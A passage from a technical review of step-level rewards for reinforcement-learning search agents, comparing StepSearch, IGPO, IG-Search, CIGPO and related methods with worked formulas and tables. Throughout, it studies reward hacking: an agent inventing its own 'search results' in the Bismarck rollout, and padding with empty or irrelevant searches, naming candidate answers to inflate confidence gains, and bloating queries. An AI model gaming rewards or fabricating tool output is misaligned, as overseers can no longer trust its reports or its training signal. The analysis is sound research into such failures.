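| Gain and penalty | 0.300 | 0.362 |

With the 3B model, the gain accounted for almost all of the improvement. The penalty alone added one point in exact match, and combining it with the gain added only 0.2 points over the gain alone, although average F1 rose from 0.386 to 0.399. Wang and colleagues conclude that the penalty doesn't improve searching on its own but does when combined with the gain. Their 3B exact match scores offer little support for the second part of that conclusion.

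With the 7B model, adding the penalty to the gain raised the average score from 0.315 to 0.362. The gain alone did slightly worse than no step reward at all, while the penalty alone did somewhat better, which is unexpected given the 3B results. Perhaps the 7B model already found most of the evidence it could and lost more by repeating itself. The tables give a single score for each setting, so differences of one or two points may be due to chance.

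The search-key reward contributed little. Removing it lowered the full 7B agent's average from 0.362 to 0.357 but raised its HotpotQA score. At 3B, adding it to the answer reward raised the average from 0.180 to 0.199, but adding it to the gain and penalty lowered the average from 0.300 to 0.294.

Wang and colleagues take the gap between the gain and the search-key reward as evidence that rewards should go to individual turns rather than the whole rollout. But the two rewards also measure different things, since the gain checks the retrieved documents and the search-key reward checks the wording of queries. A further 3B experiment suggests that this difference matters more than whether rewards go to individual turns. The agent had to answer each sub-question along the way, and was rewarded for these intermediate answers at the end of the rollout. This reward averaged 0.280, close to the gain's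 0.298 and far above the search-key reward's 0.199.

### Invented search results

The search-key reward also produced the only clear training failure that Wang and colleagues report. When they used it as the only reward for the search process, training sped up at first, but the agent became more likely to write incoherent text, and the reward could collapse.

They print one of these rollouts. The question is when the leader who wanted to unify Germany was born. The agent makes one proper search and decides that the leader is Otto von Bismarck. It then writes a query for his date of birth with broken tags, so no search takes place, and writes the "search results" itself, as a passage about Bismarck. It does this again, repeats the query several more times and answers 1 April 1815. The reference answer is 1862, so the agent gets no reward for its answer, although it had remembered the date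 correctly and the reference was wrong.

The formula explains part of this behaviour. Once a query matches the reference, repeating it carries no penalty, and the search-key reward is the same whether the results that follow are real or invented. The formula doesn't explain the broken tags, because the reward is supposed to require a correctly formatted search. Wang and colleagues say only that the agent discovered a trick in the format reward, which suggests that their format check accepted something it shouldn't have. Agents trained with this reward and no step rewards still did a little better than PPO, so either some of the runs they scored didn't collapse or they scored the agents before the collapse.

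Even when training is stable, a reward for matching reference queries is also weak because those queries don't always retrieve the evidence. In a check added to the conference version, Zheng and colleagues ran GPT-4o's reference queries through the retriever used in training. The top three results included the gold document 73% of the time, so an agent could copy the queries word for word and still miss more than a quarter of the evidence.

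### What the gain and penalty leave open

The penalty counts a document as repeated only if exactly the same document came back before. Two websites carrying the same article count as different documents, and so do two passages from one article. In the Bismarck rollout, for example, two of the three results from the only real search are passages from the Wikipedia article on the emperor William I. An agent could keep retrieving such near-duplicates without incurring the penalty. This would be hard to exploit on a corpus where each fact appears once or twice, but easier on the live web, where many sites copy each other.

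The reward also doesn't penalize useless searches, as long as their results are new. In the worked example, the agent lost a full point by repeating its query. If it had searched for recipes instead, it would have lost nothing, and might have gained a little if one of the pages shared some words with document B. The reward is therefore higher for an irrelevant search than for a second look at relevant evidence. *StepSearch* doesn't report agents that pad their rollouts with such searches, and its agents finish in fewer rounds than PPO agents, which is some evidence against padding.

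A query that returns nothing might also escape a penalty for repeated documents, because an empty list contains no repeats. *QREF* (2026), which trains a separate model to rewrite a search agent's queries, imposes a hard penalty on rewrites that produce empty or malformed results. It also rewards each rewrite according to how well it retrieves the entities needed at that step compared with the agent's own query.

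The agent may also earn too little reward for finding good evidence outside the gold documents. Suppose the gold document for the second hop of the "Revenge" question is the article on Empire Distribution, and the agent instead finds an interview that mentions the company's San Francisco office. The interview contains the answer but shares few words with the article, so the gain is small. Conversely, a page that copies the article but changes the city has a similarity close to 1, because TF-IDF compares words without checking facts. Neither case has been measured in StepSearch agents, but their good scores on three question sets that weren't used in training suggest that learning from MuSiQue's gold documents didn't make them dependent on those documents.

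Wang and colleagues observed only one item on this list, repeated searches, and they designed the penalty to reduce them. In a rollout from early in training, the agent looks up the Eastwood Park Historic District, learns that it is in North Dakota, and then searches for its location anyway. Judging by the titles, the agent had already retrieved two of the three results. A rollout from late in training uses two different queries that return six different documents. The two examples are hand-picked and come from different questions, so they illustrate the intended change but don't measure it.

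### Rewards for finding the answer in the text

A simpler way to reward retrieval is to check whether the reference answer appears in what the agent found. This check needs no gold documents, and it gives full credit to the interview that mentions San Francisco. The first training stage of DeSA, described earlier, uses this kind of reward.

*Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, Gao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reward to conversations, where a question such as "when did it open?" depends on what came before. If the reference answer is short, the agent earns the reward when any of its searches returns passages containing the answer. If it is long, the reward is the highest F1 between the reference answer and the passages from any one search. Half of this search reward is added to the reward for the agent's own answer, along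 with half of a separate reward for choosing correctly between answering, asking for clarification and declining.

When Mo and colleagues removed the retrieval reward, their 7B agent retrieved worse results and wrote worse answers on all four conversation sets. The size of the effect depends heavily on how one scores the answers:

| Question set | F1, with | F1, without | Judge's score, with | Judge's score, without |
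|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSCIT | 30.1 | 17.6 | 58.5 | 54.8 |
| QReCC | 27.4 | 11.2 | 63.6 | 60.7 |
| CORAL | 28.9 | 14.8 | 46.8 | 44.7 |

F1 fell by around half, while scores from a model judge fell by 2 to 4 points. These sets have long reference answers, so a short answer gets a much lower F1 even when it is correct. Much of the difference in F1 may therefore come from how the agents wrote their answers rather than what they found. On TopiOCQA, which has short answers, removing the reward lowered exact match from 23.3% to 20.8%. The benefit may also depend on the model's size. The 3B agent trained with all three rewards had a lower F1 on TopiOCQA than a 3B Search-R1 agent (25.2 against 26.1) and retrieved no better.

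Unlike StepSearch's gain, checking whether the results contain the answer gives no credit to the early hops. The first search in the "Revenge" rollout found the distributor's name, which the agent needed to continue, but the results didn't include the answer, "San Francisco". Like cover match, the check is also unreliable for very short answers. If the answer is "no", nearly any search would earn the full reward. Both points follow from the rule rather than from observed behaviour.

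### Checking the agent's own notes

An agent can retrieve a passage that contains the answer and still overlook it. AutoRefine, the method in *Search and Refine During Think* (2025), therefore has the agent write down the relevant information from the documents it retrieves, and checks these notes. If the final answer is wrong but the notes contain every part of the reference answer, the agent receives a reward of 0.1.

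*SIGHT* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same rule, with a reward of 0.2. Its agent writes a short piece of evidence after every search, and the program looks for the reference answer in all the evidence combined. If the agent's answer shares any word with the reference, the agent instead earns the answer's F1 score plus a small bonus for having searched. A later section covers such bonuses.

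Because the agent writes the notes, it can put the answer there without having found it. An agent that remembers San Francisco from its pretraining could write it down as evidence after a useless search. It could also list several candidate cities, as the MASKSEARCH agents did in their answers. These risks follow from the reward rule in AutoRefine and SIGHT, but neither paper reports that its agents did these things.

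Both designs limit the damage by keeping the reward small and withholding it when the answer is right. SIGHT uses GRPO, where this protects the right answer only if the group contains one. If every answer in the group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation again cancels the size of the reward, so a single rollout with good notes gets as large an advantage as a lone right answer would. The update then reinforces that rollout's wrong final answer along with its notes.

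Zhong and colleagues tested the evidence reward with a 3B model on seven question sets. The agent's average exact match was 37.30% with the full method, 36.45% with the notes but no reward for them, and 36.89% with neither. The notes therefore didn't help by themselves, and the notes and reward together added 0.4 points. Nearly all of the reward's effect was on single-hop questions, where the average rose from 40.75% to 42.45%. On multi-hop questions, where a partial reward should be most useful, it rose from 33.23% to 33.44%. The published percentages are consistent with test sets of about 500 questions each, with 125 for Bamboogle, so an overall difference of less than one point could easily be noise.

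### A higher reward with the same accuracy

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested a reference-based bonus on a larger model and harder questions in *InfoAgent*. They started from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, and gave it tools for searching and reading live web pages. They built the questions by linking Wikipedia entities and replacing names and dates with vague descriptions, so the agent must identify several entities before it can answer. One question asks for a baseball pitcher's first team and describes his birthplace only as a Virginia county that Congress returned to the state in 1846 and that was renamed in 1920.

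Because Zhang and colleagues had built the questions themselves, they knew which entities each one required. They measured an agent's recall as the share of these entities that appeared in the text it had retrieved, and used it as a bonus for failed rollouts:

$$r = \min\left(r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\, r_{\text{recall}},\ 1\right)$$

The paper has "max" where this formula has "min", but it describes the function as reserving the highest score for right answers. $r_{\text{correct}}$ is 1 if a model judge accepts the answer and 0 if not. With λ = 0.9, a rollout that finds every entity but answers wrongly earns 0.9.

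A small language model detects entities by scoring how well a retrieved text matches an entity's name. It was chosen over matching exact names or web addresses because it produced more bonuses above zero, which is a practical reason and doesn't show that it is accurate. A detector that accepts more matches also gives an agent more chances to earn the bonus for text that merely looks relevant.

At λ = 0.9, the training reward stayed about 0.2 higher than without the bonus. Accuracy on the training questions showed no significant difference, and the scores on three sets of web-research questions were slightly lower:

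| Question set | No bonus | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |
| BrowseComp-ZH (in Chinese) | 29.2% | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Xbench-DS | 40.9% | 39.6% | 37.5% |

A higher reward with flat accuracy may not be reward hacking. The bonus rewards entities that failing agents were already finding, so it would raise the reward even if the agent's behaviour never changed. If about half the rollouts failed, an increase of 0.2 would mean that the failed rollouts contained roughly 45% of the target entities. Showing hacking would require evidence that recall rose during training while accuracy stayed flat, and a reward gap that stays near 0.2 doesn't suggest that recall rose much.

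Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for why the bonus didn't help. The first is that it arrives at the end of the rollout, so the search that found an entity gets no feedback of its own. This is plausible, but StepSearch's reward for intermediate answers also arrived at the end and helped a 3B model a good deal. The second is that the training questions were easy enough that the agent could learn most of what it needed from the correctness reward.

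The way they selected the questions supports this second explanation. They first trained the model on 14,000 demonstrations, then kept only questions that it solved in 25% to 75% of its attempts. A bonus for partial success is most useful when every rollout in a group fails, because the group would otherwise give no training signal. With eight rollouts, that happens about 10% of the time for a question the agent solves in 25% of attempts, and 0.4% of the time for one it solves in 50%. Few groups therefore needed the bonus. An untrained 3B model rarely gets a MuSiQue question right, so many more of its groups would need it.

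In groups where at least one rollout is right, a large bonus can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose that one of four rollouts is right, another finds every entity but answers wrongly, and the other two find nothing. At λ = 0.9 the rewards are 1, 0.9, 0 and 0, which give advantages of 1.10, 0.89, −1.00 and −1.00. GRPO then reinforces the wrong answer almost as strongly as the right one. Without the bonus, the advantages would be 1.73 for the right rollout and −0.58 for the other three. Giving the bonus only in groups where every rollout failed would avoid this problem, and would also show whether the benefit of a recall bonus comes from those groups.

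## Step rewards based on the model's confidence in the answer

A reward based on the agent's own confidence needs only the reference answer, whereas InfoAgent's recall bonus and StepSearch's gain require a record of what the agent should find. After each search, a program calculates how likely the agent would be to give the reference answer if it had to stop there. The reward for that turn is the increase in this probability. Several recent methods build on Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO), a version that Wang and colleagues (not the team behind StepSearch) presented at ICLR 2026.

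### Measuring the gain of a turn

The program takes the rollout up to the end of a turn and appends a fixed sentence, "Now there's enough information to answer", followed by the reference answer between answer tags. The agent doesn't write any of this. The program only reads off the probability that the agent's model gives to each token of the answer. If the answer has $L$ tokens $a_1,\dots,a_L$, and $h_t$ is everything in the rollout up to the end of turn $t$, the agent's confidence is

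$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log \pi_\theta(a_j \mid h_t, a_{<j})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the agent being trained. The gain of turn $t$ is

$$g_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}$$

Averaging the log-probability over tokens keeps long answers comparable with short ones. For a one-token answer, a rise in probability from 10% to 50% is a gain of 1.61. A rise from 0.1% to 1% earns more, 2.30, because the logarithm measures relative change, although the agent would still almost never give the right answer.

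Wang and colleagues show a rollout for a question about the birthday of the mother of Augusta Marie of Holstein-Gottorp. The first search returns an article about Augusta Marie and has a gain of −0.39. The second finds her parents' names, for a gain of 0.45, and the third looks up her mother and finds the date, for a gain of 0.78. Looking up Augusta Marie is a sensible way to identify her mother, but Wang and colleagues describe the first retrieval as a failure that the reward rightly penalises. The article also gave Augusta Marie's own birth date, which may have shifted the model's probability away from the correct date.

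Scoring the answer after every turn lengthens a training step by less than 0.02%, because a single pass through the model covers all the turns.

### Combining gains with the outcome

The final turn earns the F1 score of the answer, or a negative penalty if the format is wrong. Gains and F1 scores have different scales, so IGPO normalises them separately. It pools the gains of every search in every rollout for a question, subtracts their mean $\mu$ and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$. It does the same with the outcome rewards. Writing $\tilde{r}_k$ for the normalised reward of turn $k$, the return of turn $t$ in a rollout of $T$ turns is

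$$R_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,k-t}\,\tilde{r}_k$$

This return replaces the GRPO advantage for all tokens the agent wrote in turn $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 1, so a turn gets full credit for everything that follows it. The first search about Augusta Marie can therefore have a positive return despite its negative gain.

The method's main advantage is that the gains still provide a training signal when every rollout in a group has an F1 of 0 and the outcome reward provides none.

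### Results and a rerun

Wang and colleagues trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with Google as the search engine, 16 rollouts per question and up to 10 turns. The table shows F1 averaged over the seven usual question sets:

| Reward | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only (GRPO) | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Gains only | 34.6 | 53.5 |
| Gains and outcome | 48.9 | 60.2 |

At both model sizes, the agent trained only on gains did worse than the GRPO agent on all three single-hop sets and better on all four multi-hop sets, which is roughly what one would hope for from a reward for intermediate searches. Combining the gain and outcome rewards worked much better than using either alone. How the gain was calculated mattered less. Using plain probabilities instead of logarithms gave a 7B average of 59.4, and normalising those gains together with the outcomes gave 58.7.

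The 16.6-point gap at 3B probably overstates the benefit, because the GRPO agent was weak. Its average F1 was 32.3, about the same as the exact match of 32.5 that Jin and colleagues reported for their instruction-tuned 3B agent, even though F1 is the more lenient measure. This comparison is rough because the two agents used different search engines.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization*, compared IGPO with other methods using the usual E5 retriever, five rollouts per question and at most four turns. IGPO averaged 36.3% exact match with a 3B model and 41.7% with a 7B model, against 32.5% and 38.4% for Search-R1. This improvement is useful but far smaller than in the original paper. GiGPO, which compares actions taken from the same situation in different rollouts, did slightly better than IGPO, at 37.0% and 42.8%. IGPO's entropy (the variety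 in what the agent writes) also fell quickly, which they interpreted as the agent settling too early on a narrow range of behaviour. They were promoting a rival method, which uses information gains to decide which unfinished rollouts to continue and scored 39.9% and 44.6%.

A confidence reward also repeats any fault in the reference answer at every turn. For one training question, about who wrote *Childhood*, the only accepted answer is Leo Tolstoy. The agent found a book of that name by Nathalie Sarraute, received a gain of −0.81 for that turn, and then answered with her name. Wang and colleagues report many such ambiguous questions in the training data. IGPO did worse than GRPO on about 3.6% of test questions, and they attribute most of these cases to the ambiguous training questions.

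### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards for progress have a long record of going wrong. In a well-known early experiment, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal and no penalty for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several faults of this kind to a common cause and described a form of extra reward that avoids them. The designer picks a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that gives every state a value, and the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ is

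$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent now loses as much reward by moving away from the goal as it gains by moving back. Adding a reward of this form doesn't change which behaviour is best, even if the potential is a poor guide to progress. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other kind of added reward can make a worse behaviour optimal unless one knows more about the task.

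IGPO's raw gains have this form, with the agent's confidence as the potential and $\gamma = 1$. Over a rollout with $n$ searches, the intermediate values cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} g_t = (\Phi_1 - \Phi_0) + (\Phi_2 - \Phi_1) + \dots + (\Phi_n - \Phi_{n-1}) = \Phi_n - \Phi_0$$

The sum of the raw gains depends only on the agent's first and last confidence values. The three gains in the Augusta Marie rollout add up to 0.84, and a fourth search that left the agent's confidence unchanged would have added nothing. An agent therefore can't raise the total by repeating itself, or by losing confidence and then recovering it.

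For the guarantee to hold, the shaping term must use the same discount as the return and the potential must be zero at the end, according to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), which applies shaping to multi-turn agents. IGPO meets only the first condition. Shaping that met both would subtract $\Phi_n$ when the agent answers, but IGPO's final turn carries only the outcome reward, so the agent keeps its earlier gains even if the rollout ends badly.

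Taking them back would restore the guarantee but remove most of the benefit. The raw shaping rewards from turn $t$ onwards would then add up to $-\Phi_{t-1}$, which is fixed before the agent writes its query in turn $t$. The sum would be the same for every query, so a group of failed rollouts would again teach the agent nothing on average. IGPO gets a signal from failed groups because it breaks this condition.

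The guarantee may also depend on whether the potential changes during training. *PGPO* (2026), which estimates potentials from groups of rollouts, gives the classical result for fixed potentials. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) cites later work that extends this result to potentials that change over time, but *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential is updated along with the agent. In IGPO, the agent supplies the potential, so each update to the agent also changes the potential.

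### What normalisation changes

The cancelling sum holds for raw gains, but IGPO trains on normalised ones. A search with no gain then scores

$$\frac{0-\mu}{\sigma}$$

which is zero only if the group's mean gain is zero. With a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, it scores +0.2. An empty search earns a reward because the average search in the group did harm. For a rollout with $n$ searches, the normalised gains add up to

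$$\frac{\Phi_n - \Phi_0}{\sigma} - n\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

The second term depends on how many searches the agent makes, not on what they find. It rewards each search when the mean is negative and penalizes each search when the mean is positive.

The table shows four invented rollouts, all ending in wrong answers with an F1 of 0. The seven gains have a mean of −0.17 and a standard deviation of 0.36.

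| Rollout | Gains of its searches | Raw total | Normalised total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.58 |
| B | −0.8 | −0.8 | −1.74 |
| C | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.63 |
| D | −0.4, 0, 0, 0 | −0.4 | 0.79 |

Rollouts C and D begin with equally harmful searches, but D then makes three more searches that find nothing. The update discourages the harmful search in C but encourages the one in D. It also encourages all three empty searches, whose returns are 1.42, 0.95 and 0.47. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that bonuses given at every step can favour longer attempts and delay the end of the task.

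The bonus for each empty search shrinks as empty searches become more common, because they pull the group's mean towards zero. If some rollouts in the group are right, the outcome reward also counts, and padding that leads to wrong answers or broken formats lowers it.

With a positive mean, the opposite happens, and a search that brought the agent closer to the answer can get a negative score. If the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation 0.5, a search with a gain of 0.2 scores −0.2. This gives the agent a reason to stop early when the other searches went well.

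How often the mean falls below zero is unknown. When Zhang and colleagues trained an IGPO agent, successful rollouts had much larger total gains than failed ones, so negative means are most likely in groups where every rollout fails, which are also the groups with no outcome reward to offset the bonus. The gains add up to −0.81 and −0.38 in the two failed rollouts that Wang and colleagues show, but two selected examples can't establish a rate.

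The rerun shows no sign of heavy padding. At test time, the 3B IGPO agent averaged from 1.36 searches per question on TriviaQA to 2.39 on MuSiQue, well below the limit. It searched more than the agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method on all five datasets for which they give counts. A controlled comparison, described in a later section, reports that an IGPO agent over-searched and that IGPO failed on a base model.

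### Naming candidates before searching

The history $h_t$ includes the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can change its measured confidence through what it writes. Suppose an agent working on the "Revenge" question partly recalls that the distributor is in San Francisco or Los Angeles. If it had to answer at once, it would give each city a probability of 10%. It writes that the company is probably in one of these two cities, runs a search that finds no evidence, and now gives each city 45%. If each name is one token, the gain is log(0.45 / 0.10) = 1.50 whichever of the two is right.

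Naming both cities in the final answer would lower its best possible F1, but this reward does not penalize naming them in the reasoning. The shaping condition above would have prevented the problem, because the agent would lose the 1.50 at the end.

Writing down a guess doesn't always increase the reward. If the company is in a third city, whose probability drops from 10% to 1%, the guess lowers the turn's reward by 2.30. On average, guessing raises the model's confidence in the right answer only if its first set of probabilities didn't make full use of what it knows. That is plausible for facts that a model recalls after a little reasoning. The reward would then reinforce recall in a turn that was supposed to teach searching.

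Wang and colleagues report no measurement of this behaviour, but they claim that the reward isn't subject to hacking. They argue that an unstable reward would normally have made training collapse, whereas agents trained on gains alone matched or beat the GRPO agents. That rules out a severe failure, but an agent could still search somewhat better than before while collecting part of its reward by naming candidates.

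Their test for unfaithful reasoning is also inconclusive. They took questions that both the IGPO and the GRPO agent had answered correctly, removed the final answers and asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to work out the answer from the remaining reasoning. For the 7B agents, Gemini succeeded on 92.0% of IGPO rollouts and 89.0% of GRPO rollouts. For the 3B agents, the figures were 94.6% and 91.2%. The researchers conclude that IGPO's reasoning is more informative, but reasoning that contains the right answer passes this test easily, whether the agent got that answer from a document or from memory.

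The paper also argues theoretically that larger gains lower a bound on the error rate. The argument assumes that turns with less clear reasoning are expected to earn less, so it can't show that the reward is safe from turns that earn gains by other means.

The closest published diagnostic is for a different kind of agent. *InfoPO* (2026) rewards an assistant for asking a user questions whose replies change what the assistant is likely to do next. Vague questions such as "Could you tell me more?" might earn this reward by drawing out long replies that lack the details the assistant needs, so the paper compares the gains from vague and specific questions, matched for length. For a search agent, one could compare turns that name a candidate answer with turns that don't. A more direct test would measure confidence twice in each turn, once after the agent has written its query and again after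 the results arrive. This would separate the change due to the agent's own text from the change due to the search.

### A comparison with random documents

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *IG-Search*, compare the agent's confidence after a search with the confidence it would have had if the search had returned irrelevant documents. Their agent follows the AutoRefine format from the previous section, in which the agent writes notes after each search. For each search, the program removes the documents and notes and puts in a pair from another question in the training batch. It does this three times:

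$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \log \pi(a \mid C_t^{\mathrm{real}}) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\log \pi(a \mid C_t^{\mathrm{rand},\,j})$$

Here $C_t^{\mathrm{real}}$ is the actual history and the other three contexts contain the substitutes. The logarithms are again averages over the answer's tokens. Random documents have about the same length and layout as real ones, so the difference should come mainly from their content. Comparing with an empty context instead lowered average exact match from 0.430 to 0.403, which was no better than leaving out the gain.

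The reward goes only to the tokens of the query. Each token gets the rollout's usual GRPO advantage plus 0.3 times the processed gain, divided by the number of tokens in the query. The method doesn't subtract a group mean from the gain, so an empty search with a gain of zero gets no bonus, which prevents the padding described above.

It also partly removes the effect of candidate names. The agent's earlier reasoning and its query appear in both the real and the random contexts, so whatever they add to its confidence largely cancels out. This effect can be large. In one printed example, the question asks for the father of the "father of modern experimental psychology", and the answer is Maximilian Wundt. The agent's confidence is −2.07 after the first search and rises to −0.41 when it writes that it needs to find Wilhelm Wundt's father and searches for him.

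A before-and-after measure like IGPO's would credit the second turn with the full rise of 1.66. But confidence still rises to −1.15 when random documents and notes replace the real ones. So 0.92 of the rise came without any relevant results, and IG-Search credits the turn with only the remaining 0.74. The example shows that a turn's text can account for more than half of a before-and-after gain. It isn't a case of gaming, because the agent didn't name a candidate in this turn.

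An agent can exploit this reward through its notes. The program replaces the notes along with the documents, so they affect only the real context. An agent that remembers the answer can therefore write it in its notes after a useless search and receive a gain. A variant that replaced only the documents kept the notes in both contexts, and average exact match was almost unchanged at 0.428. But the notes may then carry real evidence from the search into the random context and hide a good query's contribution. Leaving the notes out of both contexts would avoid both problems.

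A query that includes a candidate answer can also earn a gain without finding evidence for it. If the agent searches for "Empire Distribution San Francisco", the results will probably mention San Francisco whether or not they say anything about the headquarters, while random documents usually won't. *Dr. Free* (2026) uses a stricter comparison when rewarding a model for writing training questions. It takes the confidence with the full evidence and subtracts the highest confidence from any of several shortcuts, such as reading one passage alone. A similar comparison for searches would need documents that mention the answer without supporting it, which are harder to collect than random ones. Liang and colleagues don't measure how often their agents exploit either gap.

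### Long queries and fewer searches

They do report two other ways in which agents responded badly to the reward. In the first, the bonus was not divided by query length, and the agent learned to write abnormally long queries. Average exact match fell from 0.430 to 0.408. Without the division, every token receives the full bonus. At a gain of 2, the bonus is 0.6 per token, so a five-token query receives 3 in total and a twenty-token query receives 12. With the division, both receive 0.6 in total.

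The second problem came from negative gains. About 27% of searches had a gain below −0.5, and when negative gains counted in full, the number of searches per rollout fell steadily towards 1.0, compared with about 1.85 in the standard version. Liang and colleagues describe this as giving up search altogether, though their curve approaches one search, not zero. Exact match dropped to 0.391, below the 0.403 of an agent trained without any gain reward. The standard version therefore multiplies negative gains by 0.1.

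It also ignores gains between −0.5 and 0.5, because small values often reflect what the model already knew. In one example, the agent looks up when the Eiffel Tower was completed. The query is good, but the article mentions both 1887 and 1889, which makes the model slightly less sure of the right year than random documents do, so the gain is −0.24.

With these corrections, the 3B base agent's exact match averaged 0.430 over three training runs, against 0.405 for AutoRefine, with standard deviations of 0.005 and 0.008. The advantage was 2 to 4 points for models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The reported lead over GiGPO at 3B is only 0.9 points, but it depends on an odd GiGPO score on Bamboogle's 125 questions. Liang and colleagues list that score as 64.1%, while Zhang and colleagues list it as 28.8% and give exactly the same scores on the other six sets. With the lower figure, the lead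 would be about 6 points.

In this experiment, every rollout failed on 58% of training questions at the first training step and on 10% at step 200. In one failed group, the question is who directed the film that won Best Picture for 1994. In one rollout, the agent's first search finds a passage naming *Forrest Gump* and its director, Robert Zemeckis, for a gain of 1.58. The agent leaves the director out of its notes and answers with a producer's name. In another rollout, the agent searches for "best picture movies" and gains 0.08. Both answers are wrong, but only the first query receives a bonus.

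### Gains without a valid answer

*CIGPO* (Dou, 2026) measures confidence with a frozen copy of the original model instead of the agent in training. In its formula, the frozen model sees only the question and the evidence the agent has read, so the agent can't raise the gain by naming candidate answers in its reasoning. Because the model is frozen, the potential stays fixed throughout training. The task is easier than open search because the agent picks numbered passages from a closed collection and has at most three turns.

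Dou trained a 3B Qwen model on 1,000 HotpotQA questions. With an outcome reward alone, F1 reached 0.430 at step 50, but the output format then broke down, and by step 150 every output was invalid. All rollouts received the same penalty of −2, so the advantages were zero and the agent couldn't recover. With the gain reward, training didn't collapse, and F1 reached 0.518 at step 200. Each group had only two rollouts, which makes identical rewards more likely, and each method had a single run. Dou suggests that any intermediate reward with enough variation might have prevented the collapse, so the result is weak evidence that confidence was the right thing to reward.

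More revealing is a breakdown of the gains by how the rollout ended. It pools test rollouts from four points in training:

| Result | Rollouts | Average total gain | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (F1 above 0.5) | 1,811 | 4.06 | 1.5 |
| Partly correct | 390 | 3.28 | 1.4 |
| Wrong, valid format | 1,251 | 2.10 | 1.3 |
| Invalid format | 520 | 2.97 | 2.0 |

Gains were highest in correct rollouts. This would be expected if gains reflect useful evidence, but easy questions could produce the same pattern. Rollouts with an invalid format all had an F1 of zero, yet they received 73% as much gain as correct rollouts, and more than rollouts with a wrong answer in a valid format.

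This probably has an innocent explanation in many cases. At the last checkpoint, 12.3% of outputs were invalid and 12.1% lacked an answer, so most of these agents seem to have read relevant passages and never answered. The design does little to discourage that, because the format penalty applies to the final turn and, unlike IGPO, CIGPO doesn't carry later rewards back to earlier turns. The choice of passages can therefore be reinforced even when no answer follows.

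It is less clear whether the agent learned to take advantage of this. Invalid outputs fell from 31.5% at step 50 to 4.4% at step 100, then rose to 12.3% at step 200. Exact match fell from 0.242 to 0.150 over the last hundred steps, while F1 kept rising. The weight on gains was increasing over those steps, which might explain the late rise in invalid outputs. But if the program applies the weight before normalising the gains, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. One run is not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

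Dou proposes leaving malformed turns out of the gain calculation. That would remove gains from broken tool calls, but an agent that reads several passages correctly and then fails to answer would still receive them. Giving the gains only when a rollout ends with a valid answer would cover both cases, but it would also discard the training signal from good searches in rollouts that break the format at the end.

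## Rewards and penalties for the number of searches

The step rewards covered so far depend on what a search finds or how a query is worded. A designer can also reward or penalize the number of searches, which requires little more than counting them. Bonuses are meant for agents that answer from memory when they should look something up, and penalties for agents that keep searching when they could already answer.

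### Bonuses for searching

R1-Searcher begins with a training stage that ignores whether the answer is right. If $n$ is the number of searches in a rollout, the search bonus is

$$R_{\text{search}} = \begin{cases} 0.5 & \text{if } n \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } n = 0 \end{cases}$$

and correct formatting earns another 0.5. This stage uses only 350 questions, because its purpose is to teach the agent to call the search engine at all. Song and colleagues then drop the bonus and train on about 8,100 questions with the F1 reward described earlier. They report that a Llama model that missed the first stage never searched and answered every question directly.

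The bonus is flat, so extra searches earn nothing. The format rules also forbid the agent from writing its own "retrieved documents" without searching, which it had done during development. But the bonus doesn't depend on the query's content, so on the "Revenge" question, a search for tomorrow's weather would earn the full 0.5. The main safeguard is that the stage is short, and once it ends, a useless search earns nothing.

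Training on harder questions can also make an agent search more, even without a bonus for searching. When Song and colleagues replaced their most difficult training questions with easier ones, the agent searched less, and its average cover match fell from 60.8% to 58.8%.

Dao and Le (2025), in *ReZero*, reward every search after the first. With a bonus of $b$ per retry, their rule amounts to

$$r_{\text{retry}} = \begin{cases} b \times \max(n-1,\,0) & \text{if the rollout contains a complete answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

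The answer has to be present but need not be correct. Dao and Le argue that this condition rewards productive persistence, but an agent that runs five irrelevant searches and then answers wrongly still receives $4b$. They also describe a reward for varied queries that penalises near-duplicates. It would discourage an agent from repeating one query, but not from sending five unrelated ones. This reward isn't among the four they list for their experiment.

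In that experiment, a 3B Llama model learned to answer questions about 341 passages on an Apollo mission, 32 of which were kept for testing. Accuracy peaked at 46.88% (15 of 32 answers right) with the retry bonus and 25.00% (8 of 32) without it. Each peak is the best result from repeated tests on the same 32 passages, so the gap is less certain than it looks. Both agents later fell to 0%, by step 450 with the bonus and step 700 without it. The agent with the bonus may have collapsed earlier because it had learned to collect retries, but Dao and Le report accuracy rather than search counts, and the other agent collapsed too.

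Shi, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Pangu DeepDiver*, trained a 7B model on the live web with a stricter bonus. For rollout $i$ it is

$$b_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \text{ searched and is right, and no rollout without a search is right} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An empty query followed by a wrong answer earns nothing. (SIGHT's small bonus for searching has a weaker condition, that the answer share a word with the reference.) An agent could still make a pointless search and then answer from memory. If every rollout in the group does this, there are no correct rollouts without a search, so every right answer gets the bonus.

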